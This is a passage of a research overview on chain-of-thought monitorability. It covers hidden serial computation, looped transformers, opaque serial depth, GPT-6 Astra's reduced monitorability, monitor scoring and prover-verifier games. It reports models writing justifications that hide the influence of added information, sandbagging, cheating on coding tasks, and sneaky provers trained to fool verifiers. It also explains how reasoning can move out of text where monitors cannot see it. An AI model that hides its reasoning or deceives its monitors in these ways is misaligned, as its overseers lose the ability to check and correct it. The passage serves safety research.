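The researchers also used larger models or longer training for some tasks, so better examples don't explain all of the improvement. But the size of the gains suggests that the constraint caused only part of the original failure.

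Their most useful comparison involves a single addition model partway through training. While its choices were still mixtures, it got every digit right in 90.5% of its answers. When the researchers converted it into a program with definite choices, that fell to 14.2%. The model had evidently found a solution that relied on blending several variables, which the readable version could not carry out. Training until the choices were fully sharp raised accuracy to 56.1%, so the model partly adapted to the constraint but remained well below its earlier peak.

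Some of the readable solutions that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand also scale poorly with input length. Their addition program needs n + 2 layers for numbers with n digits. Their frequency program uses a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, for N positions and V possible symbols. With six symbols, doubling the input length would make the table about 64 times as large. They don't claim these programs are the most efficient possible.

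Reading the code did help Lee and colleagues find mistakes that tests had missed. One program scored 100% at counting symbols but answered "six" when a symbol appeared seven times. It had counted correctly, but "seven" was not on its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. After the researchers added such examples, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 inputs within the permitted length. The frequency programs, however, ran to more than 2,000 lines of Python, and the researchers could explain particular errors but not the complete algorithm.

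### When a simplified version stops matching

Researchers can also simplify a model after training, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most or by grouping similar activations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, holding back certain kinds of examples for testing.

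The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on held-out kinds. In some cases, the original handled the held-out inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. In others, the simplified version did better, so an analyst relying on it would have concluded that the original's algorithm was more general than it was.

An experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how simplifying a network can remove part of its computation. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. If the test data had depended only on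 the easy feature, the simplified network would have seemed like a perfect substitute for the original.

A sparse model trained with bridges could have the same problem, since it learns to match the dense model on ordinary Python. Unusual inputs, such as very long lists or code with misleading comments, would be a better test of whether the two models use the same algorithm.

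## What can a model work out without writing it down?

Developers have to add sparsity, modules and concept layers deliberately, but written reasoning arises partly without design, because hard enough problems force an ordinary transformer to write out its steps. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, regards this as good luck and warns that it could end if models shift to reasoning in hidden states.

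How much this helps a monitor depends on how hard a problem has to be before the model needs to write.

### Five cups and a hundred swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model has to work out their final order from a list of swaps. The list might begin like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 3rd | C B A D E |
| 3rd and 5th | C B E D A |
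| 1st and 2nd | B C E D A |

A model that can write out its steps adds one line per swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a few layers can produce it, and the model can reuse those layers to write 100 lines.

A model that has to answer immediately gets only one pass through its layers. If each layer handled one swap, a 60-layer model would run out of layers after 60 swaps.

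A faster method exists because the model can combine two swaps without knowing where the cups are. Together, the first two swaps always move whichever cup is in 1st place to 5th, the one in 5th to 3rd, and the one in 3rd to 1st. One set of layers could combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all in parallel. That turns 100 swaps into 50 rearrangements, and further rounds of combining leave 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. If each of these seven rounds took two layers, 14 layers would be enough for 100 swaps, and 60 for about a billion.

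In principle, a large model therefore doesn't have to write anything to track 100 swaps, although training might not find the parallel method. Other calculations seem to have no such shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors are secret, and repeating the process on the result. Cryptographers have designed puzzles on the assumption that nobody can get the hundredth result without working through the previous 99. A model that writes nothing can do only as many of these steps as its layers allow.

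### What the theorems prove

The mathematical results concern what happens as the input gets longer while the number of layers stays fixed. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits whose size grows no faster than a power of the input length and whose gates can check whether a majority of their inputs are on. The theorem holds if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

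The five-cup problem belongs to a class called NC¹, in which circuit depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. It is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because a TC⁰ method for solving it would give a TC⁰ method for every other problem in the class. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists without writing down intermediate steps. The argument needs at least five cups, because the rearrangements of four have enough structure that a fixed-depth circuit can track them.

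Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a version in 2024 that doesn't need this assumption, but it applies to a weaker kind of transformer, in which each number has a fixed number of bits however long the input is. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems in AC⁰. Circuits in this class can't determine whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones, and mathematicians have proved that they can't solve the cup problem either.

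Writing enough steps removes these limits. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, but that a number proportional to the input length is enough for problems like the cups, given a small change to the standard design. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at a time.

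These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also don't determine how long a problem a particular model can solve without writing. That limit rises if the model has more layers or learns a better parallel method. The theorems don't require the text to be readable either. A transformer that needs to store intermediate results could in principle write them in a code that only it can use.

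### Passing on numbers instead of words

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried to avoid this limit with a method called Coconut, which feeds the final hidden state straight back into the model as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Each of these "continuous thoughts" gives the model another full pass through its layers, so it can do long serial calculations without writing them down. The intermediate results are lists of numbers that people can't read directly.

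Earlier methods for this kind of latent reasoning did worse than written reasoning in models above 1 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. In June 2026, a new design matched written reasoning at 3 billion parameters. It processes a set of hidden positions in parallel, running them through the same layers several times, and finishes the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster.

The hidden states in this design were fairly readable. During training, each hidden position had to predict a token from a correct written solution. The method didn't work well without this supervision, so a form of legibility pressure helped the model reason. When the researchers converted the finished model's hidden states into tokens, they recovered the expected steps and sometimes other valid ones. But the design has the same weakness as a concept bottleneck with soft scores, because a hidden state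 that predicts the right token can also carry information that the token doesn't reveal.

Another design keeps the written tokens and adds a hidden channel beside them. The machine-learning researcher Raschka describes the full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, which mixes the previous position's final hidden state into the next input. With this change, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems with the same or better accuracy. Some of the reasoning seems to have moved from the text into hidden states. However, the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether a model enlarged in the conventional way would also have written less.

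### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes each token through some of its layers more than once before producing the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layers' worth of serial computation. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Both can still write a chain of thought, but looping lets them do more hidden computation before each token.

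Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer's weights only once, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. A developer therefore needs to know whether the second pass is as useful as 22 new layers would be.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this with 116 training runs. All their models were 20 layers deep, counting repeats. Some had 20 different layers, while others ran a middle block two, four or eight times. The loss followed

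L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

N_once is the number of parameters that run once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is how many times that block runs, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repeats would be useless.

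The fitted value of φ was 0.46, so four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 different blocks (4^0.46), and eight passes are worth about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion. With equal training compute, the four-pass models' losses were 0.05 to 0.08 higher than those of ordinary models. The gap was still 0.061 in a test with about 20 times as much compute as the largest of the 116 runs, so the looped model gave the correct token about 94% as much probability as the ordinary model did. Adding extra residual streams between the loops raised φ to 0.65, so better designs can recover part of the difference.

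A different comparison favours looping. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper summarised by Raschka, tests mixture-of-experts models that run the middle half of their layers twice. It makes the looped models narrower to keep the arithmetic per token the same, then adds experts to restore the total number of parameters. These models needed roughly 7–18% less training compute than ordinary ones to reach the same loss. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary models they were compared with, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

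The average loss also combines skills that looping affects differently. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, earlier comparisons with equal compute found that looped models were worse than ordinary models at recalling facts but as good or better at reasoning. This makes sense because repeating a layer gives the model more steps but no more room to store information. So looping mainly helps with the abilities that would otherwise depend most on written steps.

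The number of loops can vary. Researchers trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a randomly varying number of loops, so users could choose 8, 32 or 64 when running it. Its score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematics and programming kept improving. A developer could therefore train a model with few loops and increase its hidden computation later. Varying the loops could also help an analyst. A model that might have to stop after any loop has to produce a usable prediction after each one, and a monitor could record how those predictions change.

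### Measuring hidden depth

These designs make it harder to tell how much a model can do without writing. Counting layers no longer works if the model reuses them, and researchers may not agree on what counts as a layer. In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more general measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of a computation's longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token.

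Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has turned this idea into a procedure. It treats the model as a circuit in which each operation takes two numbers and produces one, then counts the longest path between readable tokens. For an ordinary transformer, the answer is roughly

depth = layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. They appear for the same reason that 100 swaps took only seven rounds. A layer that has to add up 8,192 numbers can add them in pairs, which takes 13 rounds instead of 8,191 steps. The table applies the formula to an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens.

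| Version of the invented model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, however much reasoning it writes | 5,160 |
| With a context eight times as long | 5,340 |
| With all its layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| With 1,000 hidden states fed back instead of tokens | 5,160,000 |

Redwood finds that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly because developers have increased serial computation by having models write more. A model that fed back hidden states for thousands of steps would be far outside this range. Looped models are harder to classify. One that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers, but a developer could run those layers many more times.

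The measure is useful partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it doesn't directly measure monitorability. Redwood counts a token as readable if it got its meaning from ordinary text during the first stage of training, even if later training makes the chain of thought incomprehensible. The measure also treats all operations alike. One open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has a high figure because of long chains of very small calculations, and Redwood considers this a flaw in the definition.

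Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses its layers. Two models with the same depth could differ greatly in what they can do without writing anything down. For example, two 14-layer models could differ on the cup problem if only one had learned to combine swaps in parallel.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, these questions became urgent for a widely used model. Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, Kahn (2026) added that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks the report is probably right but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the architecture.

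OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and tries to answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, especially for long chains. It was especially large when OpenAI ran both models at medium effort. The comparison at equal effort is closer to what users get, because they choose an effort setting and not a number of tokens.

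Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because in two of the tests Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In these tests, something the researchers had added to the task changed Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. In one of them, which involved patients' opinions in health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. A monitor given only actions and final answers generally did better with Astra than with Sol, but one given everything usually did worse with Astra.

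OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason in text, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK's AI Security Institute used competition mathematics to estimate each model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

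*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 sets of tasks and compared it with the older GPT-5.5. These are some of the results without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
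| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 sets, so there weren't enough hard tasks to locate its limit. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. That reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the sets Astra had nearly mastered gave an estimate of 9 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with a range from less than 1 minute to 62 minutes.

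The scores on individual tasks are stronger evidence than any of these horizons. They show a large improvement on several tasks that need a series of steps, but Astra still fails most KenKen and Sudoku puzzles when it has to answer immediately. It still needs to write out its reasoning for many problems, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

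The same experimenters found that meaningless text can help too. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but because the model didn't write them, they couldn't carry a result from its last layer back to its first. Such filler hardly changes opaque serial depth, so a model's hidden abilities can grow with almost no increase in the number of steps that must follow one another.

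### Was it the architecture?

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to general progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the first reports by saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable but said that the reasons don't depend on architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives several reasons, including that better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning and that models are getting better at manipulating what they write. Reasoning also increasingly mixes with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise.

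The factor of two makes extreme forms of latent reasoning unlikely, but looping could still contribute. Astra should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose depth OpenAI has not published. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra would be four times as deep as Sol and Pachocki's statement would still be true. Redwood Research points out that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in ordinary models. It considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

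In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater ability to control its chain of thought when asked to. That statement doesn't cover how much Astra can do without a chain of thought, which is a separate ability, although OpenAI finds that the two have risen together. Korbak has made a broader claim on social media that monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, and not because of architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning.

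A blog post, *Astra is hard to monitor*, argues that the fall is too large for this explanation. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, not 30. This argument relies on the institute's estimate, which contamination may have inflated. The lowest estimate from the 37 sets of tasks, 9 minutes, is close to the top of the expected range.

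Raschka doubts that looping is the main cause of the shorter chains of thought, because more capable models often need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to perform similarly, and few people would conclude that Sol is much less interpretable. A model that makes fewer false starts will write less whatever its architecture. This plausibly explains some of the shorter chains of thought, but they still contain less evidence for a monitor to use, and Astra was harder to monitor in two tests even when it wrote just as much.

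Theory can't settle the matter either. Doubling a model's layers would square the number of swaps it could track by the parallel method, for example from 1,000 to a million, but would only double the number of steps it could do in repeated squaring. Most real tasks probably fall between these two cases, and how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many serial steps it needs.

What developers can do depends on the cause. If looping is responsible, they can avoid it or limit the number of loops, and accept any loss in performance. If general capability is responsible, every better model will be able to do more without writing, even if its architecture stays the same. Some critics worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go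 further even if OpenAI didn't.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A company would measure how much a new architecture or training method improves a model's performance with and without written reasoning, then compare the two gains with the historical trend. If looping raised the score without written reasoning much more than usual for the same overall improvement, that would be evidence that the architecture had moved reasoning out of the text. Redwood wants companies to publish these results and their models' opaque serial depth, and to have outsiders verify both. The reports would also cover powerful models that companies use only internally, because a company can abandon an opaque design more easily before it has built a product around it.

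## What does readable reasoning cost in accuracy and compute?

A developer can have a capable model write out more of its reasoning than it needs to, or use a smaller model that relies more on writing. Both options take extra compute. To judge whether that compute is worthwhile, the developer has to measure how much more a monitor can infer from the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 task environments, for this purpose.

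### Scoring a monitor

In each evaluation, as in the tests of GPT-6 Astra, a monitor answers a question about another model's behaviour. The researchers need to know the right answer to score the monitor, and they have three ways of getting it.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the task and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that the answer is B. If the model chooses B much more often with the hint, the monitor should be able to find signs of the hint's influence in the reasoning.

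A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list these solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict a property that researchers can verify from the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

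The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Suppose 100 answers depended on a hint and 100 did not:

| Invented monitor | Flags among the 100 that used the hint | Flags among the 100 that did not | Score |
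|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning carefully | 80 | 10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when misbehaviour is rare. If a model cheated in 1% of cases, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² would be zero. A monitor can also score below 0.25 and still be useful. One that catches 6% of the cases and never raises a false alarm scores 0.06.

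In intervention evaluations, researchers also can't tell which individual answers depended on the hint. If a model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for about three quarters of the B answers (60 out of every 80), and the metric adjusts for this. But each percentage is estimated from 30 attempts. Even if the model's true probability of choosing B were 50% in both conditions, the measured difference would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

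OpenAI's original analysis kept every problem on which the difference was positive, which would include about half of the problems where the hint had no effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by using 60% of the attempts to decide whether the hint had a clear effect on a problem and calculating the score from the other 40%, so a chance result in the first group can't inflate the score.

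They also explain why a chain of thought can be fully monitorable without being complete. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the computation. Monitorability is therefore a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness. It also depends on the monitor, so researchers should use the same monitor when they compare models.

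### Does longer reasoning help?

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable, although their monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor.

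Length alone doesn't determine the monitorability score, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied many of the same tests to an ordinary Gemma model and to DiffusionGemma, its counterpart that drafts a whole block of text at a time instead of one token after another. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every evaluation but was about as monitorable. One possible reason is that it still wrote its blocks in order, so later blocks could build on earlier ones, much as later steps build on earlier ones in ordinary reasoning.

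Harder problems usually take more reasoning, yet they can make a model less monitorable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found this in two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They suspect that when a problem is too hard for the model to solve, it relies on the hint it was given without clearly saying so. OpenAI's result is therefore a better guide to the effect of one model putting more effort into the same tasks than to comparisons between models or tasks.

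A developer can also ask the model for more text afterwards. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the model's context and asked questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and repeating the question improved it further. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more useful to the monitor than its reply. OpenAI considers these results preliminary, but the method is practical because the developer can generate the extra text only for cases that seem to need a closer look.

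### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it has more opportunity to reason in its activations instead of in text. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared monitorability between models with the same average pass rate across three benchmarks covering graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming contests.

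In general, a developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could get similar performance from a smaller model at higher effort, and the smaller model would be easier to monitor. The monitorability tax would be the extra compute used for each question.

The example below uses invented numbers. If we ignore the attention between tokens, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token, so the total number of operations is about 2 × parameters × tokens.

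| Invented option | Parameters | Tokens written | Operations | Problems solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 200 trillion | 70% | 0.45 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 400 trillion | 73% | 0.50 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 20 billion | 10,000 | 400 trillion | 70% | 0.65 |

The small model solves as many problems as the large model does with brief reasoning, but it uses twice as much compute. When both models use 400 trillion operations, the small model's accuracy is three percentage points lower. OpenAI calls both the extra compute and the lower accuracy a "monitorability tax", and it describes the lower accuracy as a slight reduction in capability in return for far more monitorability.

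The exchange works only while the small model can improve by writing more. If the large model already reasons at length, a smaller model may not be able to match it, and the developer would then have to accept lower performance. The exchange also looks better on the benchmarks because they test reasoning in the same fields as the training. A smaller model can't recover a fact it never stored by writing more tokens, so the tax could be much larger on tasks that depend on rare knowledge.

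OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was a noticeable outlier, so random variation between training runs may affect the results. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter more to a user than the number of operations. The small model in the table has to write ten times as many tokens, one after another.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to use their chain of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, not the content of the reasoning. This should encourage the model to write down whatever helps it, but it could also make the reasoning less informative. Length limits reward the model for writing less, and even without them the text might drift away from ordinary language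 because the reward doesn't require it to be readable.

OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, so OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 did not materially reduce it. OpenAI stressed that it tracked only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent late-training drop in monitorability on one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, to noise. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so many of the remaining apparent cases were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to detect. With their corrected method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

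The early rise doesn't always happen either. Xiong and colleagues trained their two small models with reinforcement learning on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. The table shows the average change in g-mean² across several sets of test questions. "Instruction following" means tasks with constraints that software can check, such as a word limit.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
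|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because each is the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The training data still clearly mattered, since science training reduced the larger model's monitorability slightly on science questions and significantly on code.

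Training on instruction following also helped when it came after training on the other three kinds of data. 600 steps of it raised the best average score from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one. But when the smaller model trained on instruction following alone, its general performance fell substantially. A developer who chose training data only to make reasoning easier to monitor could therefore lose some capability.

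Monitorability and capability rose together in some domains, while in others one fell as the other rose. When Xiong and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training instead of 4,096, it performed slightly better, but its average monitorability score was 0.29 instead of 0.36. So although a model can be easier to monitor when it reasons for longer on a given task, training that allows longer reasoning can make it harder to monitor. Training on problems the model rarely solved gave the lowest score, 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems.

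Some of the gains in monitorability may not reflect a closer link between reasoning and answers. As monitorability rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to their reasoning when answering. A model could score well on hint tests by mentioning the hint in its reasoning while taking its answer directly from the prompt. Xiong and colleagues checked for this by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changed to match. In the larger model, answers followed the altered reasoning more often when monitorability was high, which suggests that the score did reflect a link between reasoning and answers. The evidence was more mixed for the smaller model.

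A developer can also reward informative reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. The stage needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had become less monitorable for a different reason. A possible weakness is that text can carry information about an answer by stating it, without explaining how the model reached it. However, the paper reports that the training made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

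The reassuring results of 2025 may not apply to newer models, since GPT-6 Astra scored substantially lower than its predecessors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what causes two abilities that could make monitoring harder: reasoning without text and controlling what the text contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the text. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

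This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. During training, a model may get better at controlling its reasoning text but not use that ability in the monitorability tests, so its score could stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. But the UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its own pre-release testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

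### Convincing a weaker checker

A monitor tries to find out what a model did and why, but someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right needs a solution that is easy to check, even if the model found the answer in some other way. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this second kind of legibility before the current generation of reasoning models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems.

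When researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate but hard to follow. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. People could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before the model's training, but afterwards they were slower and noticeably less accurate.

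Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions checkable by turning training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two randomly assigned roles. The helpful role is to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky role is to write wrong ones that it accepts. In the next round, a new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, so it learns to resist the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers.

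Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one from any sneaky prover. In practice, it does neither perfectly. But training does make the verifier harder to fool, and in later rounds sneaky provers generally need more training to succeed.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

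- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role;
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that the verifier finds slightly less convincing than average, it gets a reward of −1. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a higher reward of −0.5. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it led to less stable progress, and they didn't test its solutions on people.

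By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and the prover had become much more accurate. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, so the more legible model made about twice as many mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

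The results also depended on the size of the verifier. The game worked similarly with verifiers pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

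The experiment's design may have made the tax larger than necessary. The same network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, perhaps because training it to be sneaky interfered with what it had learned. More importantly, the prover had to find its answer in the same text that the verifier checked, so it couldn't explore an untidy idea without making its solution less convincing. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated the tax, and suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and another rewrite its solution.

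### Rewriting a finished solution

To try this, Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to solve math problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then froze this solver. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's work and learned to write a solution that would convince a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Like the prover in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, arguing for wrong answers.

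| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver with the translator got about one problem fewer right than the solver alone, so by this measure the legibility tax had disappeared. But the prompt includes the solver's final answer and instructs the translator to end with it. A translator that wrote nonsense above that answer would keep all of the solver's accuracy.

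The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair. The solver and translator together wrote twice, first to work out the answer and then to present it, while the ordinary prover had to produce a checkable solution immediately. Kim and Lee suggest that the lack of private reasoning may be another main cause of the tax. If so, letting the ordinary prover reason before writing its solution might remove much of the difference without a translator. Their method also uses extra compute to recover some of the lost accuracy, since a second model of the same size has to read and rewrite the solver's work.

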